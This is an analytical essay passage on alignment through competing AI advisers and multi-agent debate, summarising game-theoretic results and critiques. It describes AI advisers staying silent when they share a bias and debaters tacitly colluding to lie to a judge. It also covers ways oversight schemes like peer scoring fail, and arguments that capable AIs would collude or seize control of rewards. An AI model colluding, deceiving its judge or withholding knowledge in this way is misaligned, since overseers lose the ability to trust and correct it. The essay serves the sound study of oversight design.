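The guarantee depends on the advisers responding to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a court that believes a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor wants a conviction, but prefers convicting the guilty to convicting the innocent. The defence lawyer wants an acquittal, but prefers acquitting the innocent to acquitting the guilty. Their payoffs add up to the court's, so the condition holds exactly.

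If each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the court would convict anyway. The defence lawyer adopts a rule of describing all the innocent defendants, and half of the guilty ones, as innocent. The court knows that a defendant described this way is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and acquits because it breaks ties in the defendant's favour. It reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, the same as if it convicted everyone. A prosecutor who took the defence's rule into account would expose the guilty defendants whom the defence describes as innocent.

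A judge with only one adviser may gain nothing. The regulator in the last section approved 60 drugs, of which 30 worked. It made the right decision on 70 drugs out of 100, and would have done equally well by rejecting them all. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who must guess many yes-or-no facts with advice from a single AI that wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the facts are independent, the advice rule that serves the AI best leaves the user no better off than guessing without advice. If the facts are linked, the user may gain, but gets at most 1.5 times as many right as without advice.

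### How many advisers are enough

No fixed number is enough. Two advisers with exactly opposed biases satisfy the condition, while a million with the same bias do not.

The shared bias can do harm. Suppose the two drugs work equally well, but one patient in five needs either. For a patient who needs a drug, the doctor's payoff is 0.6 if the patient is treated and 0 if not. For a patient who doesn't need one, the payoff is 0.6 without treatment and 0.5 with it, because of side effects. A doctor who knows nothing will prescribe to everyone, for an average of 0.52, since prescribing to nobody gives 0.48. A doctor who knew which patients needed a drug would average 0.6.

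If the doctor chooses between the drugs by tossing a coin, each company gains 0.2 from an average prescription, more than the 0.1 the patient loses from an unnecessary one. Each company therefore gets 0.72 if both systems stay silent and 0.64 if either is candid. Silence is an equilibrium, and would remain one if a hundred more companies with the same interest joined. The doctor loses 0.08, which is within the guarantee's limit of 0.2.

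A single adviser from an insurer that loses 0.2 on each prescription would change this. The insurer would get 0.32 by staying silent and 0.56 by telling the truth, so it would speak up. Its bias could also be smaller than the companies'. If it lost only 0.05 on each prescription, the biases would still cancel with a weight of 0.8 on the insurer and 0.2 on the companies.

A judge may need more advisers when there are more interests to balance. Suppose there are three drugs, and each maker favours its own by 0.2 and disfavours each of the others by 0.1. If every maker has an adviser, the biases cancel. If the maker of drug C has none, the best average of the other two advisers favours A and B by 0.05 each and disfavours C by 0.1. This leaves an error of 0.075 and a possible loss of 0.15.

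Numbers help most when the advisers' deviations are independent. Suppose several developers all try to build the doctor's objective into their systems, and each misses in a random direction. Collina and colleagues prove that a plain average of *k* such objectives is within *ε* of the doctor's, except with probability *δ*, if

*k* > ln(2*mn* / *δ*) / (2*ε*²)

where *m* is the number of treatments and *n* the number of conditions. With ten of each, 415 advisers are enough for a 95% chance of an error of at most 0.1. With a thousand of each, 876 are enough. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number.

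This calculation assumes that the developers' average target is correct. If the systems all learn from ratings by people who like to be given a prescription, they may all lean towards prescribing, and averaging any number of them will not remove that bias. Adding systems reduces the random part of the error but not the shared part.

Some evidence suggests that current models lean the same way. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten language models with 47 people and found that the models made very similar value-based decisions, while the people's decisions varied substantially. In the study's scenarios, the models' average priorities had a correlation of 0.99 with the people's. The models' uniformity may therefore do little harm to someone with typical values, but someone with unusual values would get advice from models that all depart from those values in the same direction.

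### A user who responds imperfectly

The basic theorem assumes that a candid adviser could lead the doctor to the exact best treatment. Collina and colleagues give two variants that don't need this assumption.

In one, the doctor honestly reports in every round how valuable each treatment currently looks. At the end, the doctor chooses a treatment at random, with better-looking ones more likely. Each treatment's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the product of *λ* and its estimated value, a rule that economists call quantal response. If *λ* is 20 and two treatments look worth 0.7 and 0.6, the doctor picks the one that looks better 88% of the time.

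This imprecision helps the proof. A doctor who always picks the treatment that looks best may switch from one drug to another because of a tiny difference in belief, so the outcome could depend heavily on which adviser became candid. Under quantal response, similar beliefs lead to similar choices, so a candid adviser only has to give the doctor a good estimate of each treatment's value.

Such estimates also assume that the doctor's information and the advisers' are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two noisy readings of the same blood test are likely to be substitutes, but two halves of a password are not, because neither half is useful alone.

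The doctor's loss is then at most 2*ε*, plus one amount for imprecise choice and another for imperfect learning. A larger *λ* reduces the amount for imprecise choice but increases the amount for imperfect learning. With three treatments, the published formula requires more than 10²⁵ rounds of conversation to keep their sum below 0.2. Real conversations might do far better than this worst case, but the theorem guarantees nothing useful about conversations of ordinary length.

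### A user who picks one adviser

In the other variant, the doctor tries all the systems, picks the one that gives the best results on average, and consults only that one. A hospital that signs a contract with a single supplier is in this position. The companies whose systems the doctor rejects still care what the doctor prescribes.

In the example with two rival drugs, A's system might begin by recommending A for everyone. B's system can persuade the doctor by recommending B for everyone except a few of the patients who need A, because that is slightly better than knowing nothing. A's system must then identify more of the patients who need B. The competition ends when one system recommends the right drug for every patient.

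The doctor again loses at most 2*ε* compared with the best that one perfectly aligned adviser could do in a conversation of the same length. This guarantee requires no assumption about how much a candid adviser could teach the doctor. If the loss were larger, any adviser who switched to the most helpful rule would win the contract, so the outcome would be the same whoever switched. In return, the doctor gives up combining the systems' answers or using one to criticise another.

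Collina and colleagues simulated this variant with small payoff tables and up to six advisers. Each adviser began with the rule it would choose without competitors. The advisers then took turns switching to rules that both they and the user preferred, until none could gain. The researchers also searched each case for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

The user's payoff was never below the guaranteed minimum. In some cases it was exactly the minimum even though *ε* was above zero, so the guarantee can't be improved in general. Going from one adviser to two gave a significant improvement in most cases. In a table based on film ratings, the bidding left the user better off than the worst equilibrium for about a quarter of the groups of advisers. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always help when the convex-hull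 condition fails.

### Tests on ratings and opinions

Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages of AI ratings come closer to a target than any single system's ratings do. They used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and film ratings from MovieLens. For each dataset, they asked GPT-4.1 to reword a prompt 100 times and treated GPT-4.1 mini's answers to each version as a separate adviser. The ETHICS prompt told the model to judge like an everyday person with common sense.

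For MovieLens, the target was the average rating people gave each film. For ETHICS, it was GPT-4.1 mini's scores under the original prompt. The researchers chose the weights on one part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mean squared error, weights adding up to 1 | 52% | 71% |
| Reduction in mean squared error, any non-negative weights | 52% | 75% |
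| Advisers with non-zero weight, out of 100, any non-negative weights | about 18 | about 26 |

The reductions are relative to the best single adviser. Because the errors are squared, a 75% reduction means the typical error fell by half. The results were similar when the researchers started from six distinct characters. For ETHICS, these included a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst. For MovieLens, each was a fan of a different film genre.

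These experiments show that when advisers miss a target in different ways, a suitable average of them can be much closer to it than any single adviser. They provide much less evidence about shared bias, because every adviser was the same model, and anything GPT-4.1 mini gets wrong under all the prompts is common to the whole group. On ETHICS, the target also came from that model, so the model's own bias could not show up as an error. On MovieLens, where the target was human ratings, it could, and a plain average of the advisers did worse than the best single adviser. If the rewordings had only added independent noise to the human ratings, the plain average should have been very accurate.

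Writing more prompts may not produce much more variety. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models detailed human profiles to imitate. The models' responses fell into clusters, whereas people's responses spread across the whole range. Adding more profiles didn't solve the problem.

A test on survey data avoids some of these difficulties. OpinionQA contains opinion poll answers from individual Americans and nine language models. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people from each of several surveys and tried to reproduce each person's answers with a weighted combination of the models' answers. The best combination was consistently closer to people's answers than the best single model, and the error generally fell as the number of models grew.

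A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), repeated this with demographic groups in place of individuals. Among political groups, the models were worst at matching people who described themselves as very conservative. Across the different ways of dividing the population, the hardest groups to match had errors 5% to 20% above the average. The researchers also warn that the theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and situations, which can be much greater than the average error these tests measure.

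A model's ratings may also be a poor guide to what it would pursue as an adviser. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered language models outcomes the models had said they preferred, in exchange for high-quality work. The models' work was no better than when they were offered outcomes they disliked, or nothing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which it is deployed. Biases that cancel out in a test may therefore not cancel out in use.

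### What else the guarantee assumes

The doctor has to know each adviser's conversation rule, and the rule has to stay fixed. Otherwise a company might gain nothing by making its system candid, because a doctor who expected the system to praise drug B would discount its praise even when the drug deserved it. Developers fix a model's weights before release, and users can learn from experience how it tends to answer. But Collina and colleagues expect the assumption of a fixed rule to become less accurate as AI systems remember more between conversations. If that happens, cheap talk may be the better model.

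The doctor and the advisers must also agree in advance on how likely each condition is, and the doctor must draw the right conclusions from the advisers' reports. A doctor who thinks a disease is ten times rarer than it is may leave it untreated even after an honest report of a positive test.

The advisers have to reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that in games of this kind, even working out one adviser's best reply to the others can be computationally intractable. An equilibrium only ensures that no adviser can gain by changing strategy alone, so the guarantee doesn't cover advisers who make side agreements.

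The original theorem assumes that all the advisers have the same information. The follow-up on personalization drops this assumption but gives a weaker guarantee. The comparison is now with a perfectly aligned adviser who knows only what every adviser knows. If one system has read trials 1 to 5 of a drug and another has read trials 4 to 8, the guarantee covers only what the doctor could learn from trials 4 and 5. The convex-hull condition needs to hold only for some subset of the advisers, and the comparison then uses the knowledge that subset shares. A larger subset makes it easier for biases to cancel, but its members may have less knowledge in common.

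Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, consider sellers who each know only the quality of their own product. Suppose two products each have an independent 50% chance of being good, and the buyer will buy one that is at least as likely to be good as bad. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 37.5% of the time. A seller who reveals nothing while the other is honest sells whenever the other's product is bad, which is 50% of the time, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Part of the problem is that the sellers share a bias, since both prefer any sale to none. Teja and colleagues prove that the buyer can restore honesty by committing to a decision rule before the sellers choose their strategies. In this example, the buyer could promise to buy only a product that is certain to be good.

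Finally, the original theorem assumes a single user. Suppose one company wants the first of two investors to know a fact but wants even more to keep it from the second, and another company has the reverse preference. If each company's AI system can treat the investors differently, each investor will learn the fact from one of the companies. If each company must release a single public model that gives everyone the same answers, both may prefer to reveal nothing. Collina and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with public models can leave every user with almost no benefit, even when personalized models would have given all of them nearly as much benefit as a perfectly aligned adviser.

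## When the debaters share interests

The guarantee in the last section weakens as the advisers' shared bias grows, and debate has the same problem. Suppose a company asks two AI systems whether it should buy more computing power. The right answer is no, but both systems would gain from the extra capacity. If one of them honestly says no, it can make its case and win, but if both say yes, the judge never hears the case against buying.

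Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studies debaters with mixed motives of this kind. A debater gets 1 point if the judge picks it as the winner. If several debaters gave the winning answer, the judge picks one of them at random. Every debater also gets a bonus, *s*, if the judge ends up with the false answer. If two debaters disagree, the truth wins. One debater's average payoff is then:

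| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lying | 0 | 0.5 + *s* |

If *s* is zero, one debater can gain only at the other's expense, as in the 2018 game. If *s* is positive, each debater does better when both lie than when both tell the truth.

### How debaters end up on the same side

If *s* is more than 0.5, the debaters' common goal matters more to them than winning the debate. Exposing a lie would win the full point but lose the bonus, so a debater whose opponent lies prefers to lie too. They don't have to communicate or trust each other to do this. The drug companies that both profited from prescriptions kept quiet for this reason. A developer can respond by raising the reward for winning, or by adding a debater who loses when the false answer is accepted, like the insurer in that example.

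A smaller bonus can have the same effect if the debaters expect to meet again. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and there is a 90% chance of another debate after each one. Suppose also that each debater lies until the other tells the truth, and then tells the truth in every later debate. A debater who tells the truth while the other is still lying gets 1 instead of 0.6 in that debate, a gain of 0.4. But it loses the bonus of 0.1 in every later debate, and there will be nine of those on average, so it expects to lose 0.9. Both therefore keep lying without ever having agreed to. Economists call this tacit coordination, and have long studied it in companies that keep their prices high without discussing them. A bonus of 0.05 is enough to keep both debaters lying when the chance of another debate is 90%, and 0.005 is enough when it is 99%.

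Tacit coordination fails if the debaters know which debate will be the last. Both would tell the truth in that one, so neither has a future bonus to protect in the debate before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Coordination also fails if the debaters don't remember earlier debates, or can't tell whether they have met an opponent before.

In a single debate with a small bonus, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, which here means telling the judge the truth, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both lied. They could agree beforehand to lie, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement, so they need a way to enforce it or to verify in advance that the other will keep it. If they have one, any bonus above zero is enough.

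### What agreement is worth

If both debaters would say yes whether or not the company needed more computing power, their agreement gives the judge no information. The judge usually won't know whether they share an interest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the debaters gain from a yes and will say yes regardless, and a 90% chance that they are honest and never wrong. A unanimous yes is certain if yes is the right answer, and has a 10% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a unanimous yes should raise the judge's confidence that yes is right from 50% to 91%, or from 10% to 53%. These figures are the same for two debaters or two hundred. A larger panel helps only if the new members make it less likely that the whole panel shares the interest.

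A unanimous no would settle the question, because debaters who gained from a yes would never answer no. Agreement is much stronger evidence when it goes against the debaters' interests, just as the engineer in the flood example was most believable when recommending very little.

Even a correct verdict doesn't settle what else the transcript conveys, as Holland and colleagues point out.

### Even and odd numbers of debaters

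In Sornwanee's full model, any number of debaters know which of two possible answers is right. They commit to answers one at a time, and each debater sees the answers given before its own. If they all give the same answer, the judge has to accept it. Otherwise, they argue for a fixed number of rounds, and in each round every debater presents one piece of evidence for its answer. The judge takes all the evidence at face value, but evidence for the right answer is slightly more convincing than evidence for the wrong one. If there are enough rounds, the answer with more debaters behind it wins, and the right answer wins a tie.

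Backward induction solves this game. It starts with what the last debater would do in every situation, then works out what the debater before it would do knowing that, and so on back to the first. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every debater's plan is the best one from any point in the game onward, including points the game never reaches.

Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and there are only two debaters. If the first has told the truth, the second gets 0.5 by agreeing and nothing by lying. If the first has lied, the second gets 1 by telling the truth and 0.6 by lying. The second therefore tells the truth either way. The first can foresee this, so it also tells the truth, which gets it 0.5 instead of nothing. Both do this even though they would prefer the judge to be wrong.

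With three debaters, two votes are enough for either answer. The last debater's payoffs are:

| Earlier answers | Third tells the truth | Third lies |
|---|---|---|
| Two truths | 0.33 | 0 |
| One truth, one lie | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Two lies | 0.1 | 0.43 |

The third debater lies unless both of the others have told the truth. If the first told the truth, the second gets 0.33 for telling the truth, because the third will do the same, and 0.6 for lying, because the third will then lie too. If the first lied, the third will lie whatever the second does, so the second gets 0.43 for lying and only 0.1 for telling the truth. The second therefore lies in both cases. The first would be outvoted if it told the truth, so it gets 0.1 for that and 0.43 for lying. All three lie, and because they agree, no debate takes place.

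The difference comes from how many debaters have to share the point. With three debaters, each answer needs two supporters to win. The deciding debater gets half the point on either side, so the small bonus makes the lie the better choice. With two debaters, the truth can win with one supporter, but the lie needs both. With four, the truth needs two supporters and the lie needs three, so the deciding debater gets more from the truth (half a point) than from the lie (a third plus the small bonus). Sornwanee proves that, in general, the debaters all tell the truth when their number is even and all lie when it is odd.

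A converse theorem covers the case where the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right but the truth is slightly harder to argue for. An odd number of debaters then all tell the truth, and an even number all lie. With two debaters, the lie wins a tie, so a debater whose opponent is honest gets 1 by lying and only 0.6 by telling the truth. Both lie, although each would prefer the judge to be right. Together, the theorems imply that the outcome depends on which answer is easier to argue for when the number of debaters is even, and on which answer the debaters prefer when it is odd. A developer who is more confident that the truth is easier to argue for than that the debaters want the judge to be right should therefore choose an even number.

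This advice depends heavily on the details of the model. Sornwanee assumes that the bonus is less than 1/*n*² for *n* debaters, which is 0.25 for two, 0.01 for ten and 0.0001 for a hundred. On a large panel, sharing the point with one more debater reduces each share very little, so even a tiny bonus could outweigh the loss. The truth's advantage in argument must also be less than 1/*n*. If evidence for the truth were more than twice as convincing as evidence for the lie, one honest debater could beat two liars, and all three would tell the truth. The theorems don't cover questions with more than two answers, where liars might split their votes.

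With three debaters, the order of answering matters too. If they answered at the same time, all telling the truth would also be an equilibrium, because anyone who lied alone would lose. But with two debaters, telling the truth is the best choice whatever the other does and in any order, provided that the bonus is below 0.5 and the truth wins when they disagree.

### Rewards that link the debaters

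A developer who can't remove a common interest may be able to offset it with rewards. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyse two ways to do this in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules and rewards that would produce a desired outcome.

One way is peer scoring, which rewards each AI system according to how well its report predicts another's. Suppose two systems each run a test on a shipment of vaccines. Half of all shipments are good, and both tests come out green when the shipment is good. When it is bad, one test comes out green and the other red, and each system is equally likely to get the red. Both systems want the judge to accept every shipment. A system that gets red knows that the other got green, while a system that gets green thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other got green too.

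Each report therefore corresponds to a forecast of the other system's report. A system's score is twice the probability that its forecast gave to the other system's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. On average, a system scores highest when its forecast matches its beliefs.

| Report | Score if the other reports green | Score if the other reports red |
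|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Red | 1 | −1 |

If the other system is honest, a system with a red result scores 1 for reporting it and 0.78 for hiding it. A system with a green result averages 0.56 for reporting it and 0.33 for claiming it was red. Honest reporting scores 0.22 more in both cases. The designer also subtracts whatever each system gains from the shipment's acceptance, so that each system's incentives depend only on its score.

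Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for two or more systems and any feasible outcome, under demanding conditions. Systems with different information or different goals must have different beliefs about their peers, because otherwise the designer could not use scores to distinguish them. The designer must also know what each kind of system believes and be able to make the rewards as large as necessary. If lying gave a system 1 point of private benefit that the designer had not cancelled, the scores in this example would have to be 4.5 times as large. If the two forecasts differed by only one percentage point, they would have to be 5,000 times as large.

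Honesty is an equilibrium under these scores, but the two systems could still score higher by colluding. If both always reported green, each would score 0.78, compared with an average of 0.67 when both are honest. Each could then gain by switching to red, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement. In another equilibrium, which needs no enforcement, one system always reports red and the other always reports green, whatever their tests show. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

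They do point to encouraging experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who first trained language models to deceive and then retrained them using peer scores. The retraining recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost, and it worked better when the models were larger relative to the expert model that helped to score them.

The other method links the systems' rewards to the difference between their actions. Suppose two AI systems each control the heating in half of a building, where the right temperature is 20 degrees. The first prefers its half 3 degrees warmer, and the second prefers its half 1 degree cooler. The owner doesn't know this, but does know that the first system's bias is always three times the second's and in the opposite direction. Each system's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred temperature, plus any penalty the owner sets for disagreement.

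| Penalty for disagreement | First system chooses | Second system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 19 |
| Very large and equal | About 21 | About 21 |
| First loses 7 times the squared difference, second loses 2 times | 20.2 | 19.8 |

Equal penalties make the systems converge on the wrong temperature. The unequal penalties work because the heavier one falls on the system with the larger bias. The owner can use the same two penalties however large the biases are, as long as one bias is three times the other. Larger penalties, calculated from the same formula, would bring both systems as close to 20 degrees as the owner likes.

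The method depends on the biases being opposed and on the owner knowing how they are related. If both systems wanted an extra 2 degrees, both would choose 22. The owner would then have no difference to penalise and no sign that anything was wrong. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not be related in a known way, and say that how best to link rewards in that case is an open problem.

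### Would capable AI systems side with each other?

These remedies assume that AI systems care about the rewards and that people control those rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect the remedies to fail once AI systems are capable enough. A page on the book's website, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, makes the case by comparing the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children may stay in power for a while if the sociopaths are feuding, and may use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. But this lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

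The essay also argues that the incentive to collude is greatest when the debate matters most. Suppose people use misaligned AI systems to work out how to align a superintelligence. If the work succeeds, those systems lose their only chance to control the future. In Sornwanee's terms, the bonus for a false answer would be enormous compared with the point for winning. The systems wouldn't need the same goals to collude, because they could divide the resources among themselves.

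The essay also claims that if people can't get good work out of one AI, adding more is unlikely to help. Sornwanee's model is a counterexample. A single adviser who slightly prefers the judge to be wrong always misleads a judge who has to accept its answer, but two such advisers tell the truth. However, this holds only when their preference for the judge to be wrong is slight, and the essay argues that it won't be.

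Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, is more hopeful. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute exchange between Irving and Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky began by suggesting that aligning superintelligent AI was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

Irving is still far from confident. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent systems. He also accepts that advanced AI may seek power because power is useful for many goals. But he thinks the outcome may depend on where training starts. A model close enough to good behaviour might stay good as it becomes more capable and helps to supervise its own training, while one further away might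 get steadily worse. If this is right, developers may be able to prevent collusion by making sure, before the debaters are capable of colluding successfully, that they are not inclined to.

Another reply is that AI systems would find it hard to trust one another. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the programmer George Hotz writes that Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AI systems could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Hotz thought each would try to persuade the other to cooperate and then defect. He traces the disagreement to whether future AI systems will resemble formal systems or remain "inscrutable weight matrices". Two programs could check each other's promises if they could read and understand each other's code. Neural networks that nobody can interpret could not do this, although a superintelligent system might understand another network far better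 than people do.

AI systems have more reason to distrust each other if they come from different developers and have different goals. They would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and a weaker system might expect the stronger ones to cheat it. A single informer could also be enough to expose the plan. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of informing on the others, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. If the 20 were copies of one model that all acted alike, the chance would be only 10%. Copies may also find it easier to cooperate, because each can expect the others to make the same choice it does. This counts against self-play, in which both debaters are copies of the same model.

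The website's essay answers this too, saying that people must know what to do after they catch an AI cheating. An informer does little good if the developer only retrains the system until the warnings stop. The essay also emphasises that people would have to get such an arrangement right on the first try.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI systems could make binding agreements and how much they would gain from them. Both could change as systems become more capable. Today's systems have little prospect of seizing the reward, so evidence that they compete honestly now would not show that much more capable ones would. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that even if AI systems never collude, the result can be only as good as debate itself. A debater who wants to expose a lie may not be able to detect it.

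## Debaters that know different things

Two debaters with different knowledge may catch more lies than either could alone. They may also find better answers by combining what each knows. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) calculates how much better those answers can be.

Young compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a single model improves by checking its own answers against written principles. The gain from debate is the difference between the score two models can reach together and the score the better of the two can reach alone.

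### Knowledge as directions

We can picture an answer as a one-kilometre walk, scored by how many kilometres it takes you towards the north-east. A model's knowledge determines which directions it can walk in. A model that can only walk east or west does best by going east, which scores 0.71, and one that can only walk north or south can score the same by going north. If the two combine their knowledge, they can walk straight north-east and score 1, a gain of 0.29.

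Young's model works the same way with many more dimensions. The directions an AI model can reach form a subspace, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The ideal answer is an arrow of length 1, and the best score an AI model can reach alone is the length of the arrow's shadow on that model's subspace. For example, the 1 km north-east arrow has a 0.71 km shadow on an east–west road.

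Let *K* be the length of the shadow for the better model. Now take the other model's subspace and remove everything the better model can already reach. What remains is at right angles to the better model's subspace. Let *p* be the length of the arrow's shadow on this remainder, which measures the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. The two shadows are the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the long side is the best score the models can reach together. By Pythagoras' theorem,

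gain = √(*K*² + *p*²) − *K*

If *K* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.1, the joint score is √0.50, or 0.707, and the gain is only about 0.007. If *p* is 0.7, the joint score is √0.98, or 0.99, and the gain is about 0.29. Seven times as much private knowledge produces about 41 times the gain. When *p* is much smaller than *K*, the gain is roughly *p*² / (2*K*), so doubling *p* quadruples the gain. At larger values of *p*, the gain grows roughly in proportion to *p*. Young calls this change a phase transition, although the formula changes smoothly. Any knowledge the second model has that is unrelated to the question adds nothing.

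The gain also depends on the angle between the two subspaces. In the simplest case, the models are equally good on every relevant dimension and differ by the same angle on each. The gain is then 3.5% of *K* at 30 degrees, 15% at 60 degrees and 41% at 90 degrees, where the models have nothing in common. The paper's own formula gives 41% as the limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees, although Young writes that the advantage grows without bound.

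### When only one model has something to add

Young describes a case of "one-sided" private knowledge, in which one debater knows the better answer and the other doesn't. But the example given doesn't fit this description, because each debater has half of the relevant knowledge and neither could produce the best answer alone. It is the two-walkers example with an added direction that both debaters know and that doesn't matter.

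In a truly one-sided case, one model could walk only east while the other could walk east and north. The second model can reach the north-east without help, so *K* is 1, *p* is 0 and debate adds nothing. Under Young's formula, two models gain from debate only if each knows something relevant that the other doesn't.

Debate could still be useful in the one-sided case, because the judge may not know which model is better. A judge who picked one at random would score 0.85 on average, and a debate that reliably revealed the better one would raise this to 1. Young's measure leaves out this benefit because it compares debate with the better model, as if the judge already knew which one to pick.

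Experiments with cooperative discussion suggest that mixed groups gain mainly from members knowing different things. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to two copies of a small model, Qwen-7B, and one stronger model. Before the discussion, Qwen-7B got 58.7% of the answers right. One exchange with a partner that was right 67.8% of the time raised the copies' accuracy by 7.9 percentage points more than an exchange with a third copy of Qwen-7B did. A partner that was right 80.2% of the time raised it by 16.9 points. With either partner, the copies corrected about 60% of their errors on problems that the partner had initially answered correctly.

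In the five settings that allowed the comparison, the group's majority answer was never more accurate than its most influential member at its best. Other members sometimes had right answers that this member lacked, but the group didn't use them. With a weaker partner, on a set of questions that required combining several facts, the others adopted many of the partner's right answers but also many of its wrong ones, and accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

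### How many debaters to add

Young's formula also applies to larger panels, with *K* as the panel's current score and *p* as the newcomer's contribution. In this table, one model starts with a score of 0.7, and each newcomer brings 0.3 of relevant knowledge that nobody else has.

| Debaters added | Joint score | Gain from the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | – |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.057 |
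| 3 | 0.872 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.922 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.048 |

Each new debater adds less than the one before, even though each brings the same amount of new knowledge. If a debater costs the equivalent of 0.05 points, the developer should stop adding debaters after the fourth. Young's approximate rule is to stop once the joint score reaches *p*² / (2*c*), where *c* is the cost of a debater. Here that is 0.09 / 0.10, or 0.9.

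The rule can end the search too early when two debaters' knowledge is useful only in combination. Suppose the question is how much rain fell on a field that got nearly all its water from irrigation. One debater knows the total amount of water the field received, and another knows how much came from irrigation. Neither figure alone is much help in estimating the rain, but subtracting the second from the first gives the answer. Whichever debater is added second therefore adds far more than the first, although Young states that the gains never increase if the developer always adds the most useful debater next.

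### When the wish to win gets in the way

Debaters may choose not to cooperate even when they could find a better answer together. Suppose one AI system knows which drugs work against a patient's infection, and another knows which drugs the patient's kidneys can tolerate. If both share what they know, the doctor chooses a treatment that scores 1. If both fight by attacking each other's proposals, the doctor falls back on a standard treatment that scores 0.7. If one shares and the other uses that information to attack the first system's proposals, the doctor gets confused and chooses a treatment that scores 0.2.

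Each system receives the joint score, plus a bonus if it fights. The bonus represents how much it cares about winning.

| | Joint score | Payoffs with a bonus of 0.2 | Payoffs with a bonus of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 1 | 1 each | 1 each |
| Both fight | 0.7 | 0.9 each | 1.1 each |
| One shares, one fights | 0.2 | Sharer 0.2, fighter 0.4 | Sharer 0.2, fighter 0.6 |

The systems act in turn. With either bonus, the second does best by copying the first, so the first is choosing between the top two rows. It shares if the bonus is 0.2 and fights if the bonus is 0.4. The threshold is 0.3, the difference between the score when both share and the score when both fight. Young proves that a sharp threshold of this kind exists in some debates between models with different knowledge.

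The order of play matters. If the systems chose at the same time, sharing would remain an equilibrium until the bonus reached 0.8, because a system that fought alone would ruin the joint score. But fighting would also be an equilibrium, even with no bonus.

Raising the reward for winning can therefore make honest debaters withhold knowledge that would help an opponent, even though it is a remedy when debaters share an interest in a false answer. Debaters in the 2018 game care only about winning, so they would always fight in a game like this one.

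Competition can also slow the exchange of knowledge without stopping it. In another part of Young's model, a debater reveals one piece of private knowledge per round. If each piece is at least a quarter as useful as the best it could reveal, the exchange may take about four times as many rounds. If it reveals only irrelevant facts, the other debater never learns anything useful. Young expects short debates to be enough for models fine-tuned from the same base model, because they have little private knowledge to exchange.

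Private knowledge makes the judge's task harder in another way. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies games in which the side that should win has more arguments available than the side that should lose. If the debaters can't see each other's arguments, the judge can rank all the possible arguments at random in advance and favour whoever presents the higher-ranked one. The wrong side then wins 10% of the time if it has one argument against nine, and 1% of the time if it has one against 99. In general, no rule can make the error shrink faster than the ratio of wrong-side to right-side arguments. When both debaters know all the available arguments, the judge can use rules whose error shrinks much faster.

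### What it takes to pool knowledge

Young assumes that debate brings together everything the debaters know, so the joint score is an upper bound on what debate can achieve. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that a decision based on debate or voting cannot be more informative than one based on all the participants' information.

Debaters can fall far below this ceiling even when they are honest. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of a customer who ordered one of two equally common types of connector. One AI knows which type the customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, and a judge who hears only these probabilities learns nothing. If each AI names the type it knows, the judge can tell whether they match. In tests that also included other product specifications, combining the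 AI systems' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60.

It also helps if one AI can ask the other for the information it needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one AI had a table of repair instructions and a second knew which error code had come up. Under a tight limit on message length, they solved all 100 cases when the second AI gave the code first, but only 74 when the first had to send entries without knowing the code. A debate that lets one side question the other has this advantage over an exchange of prepared speeches.

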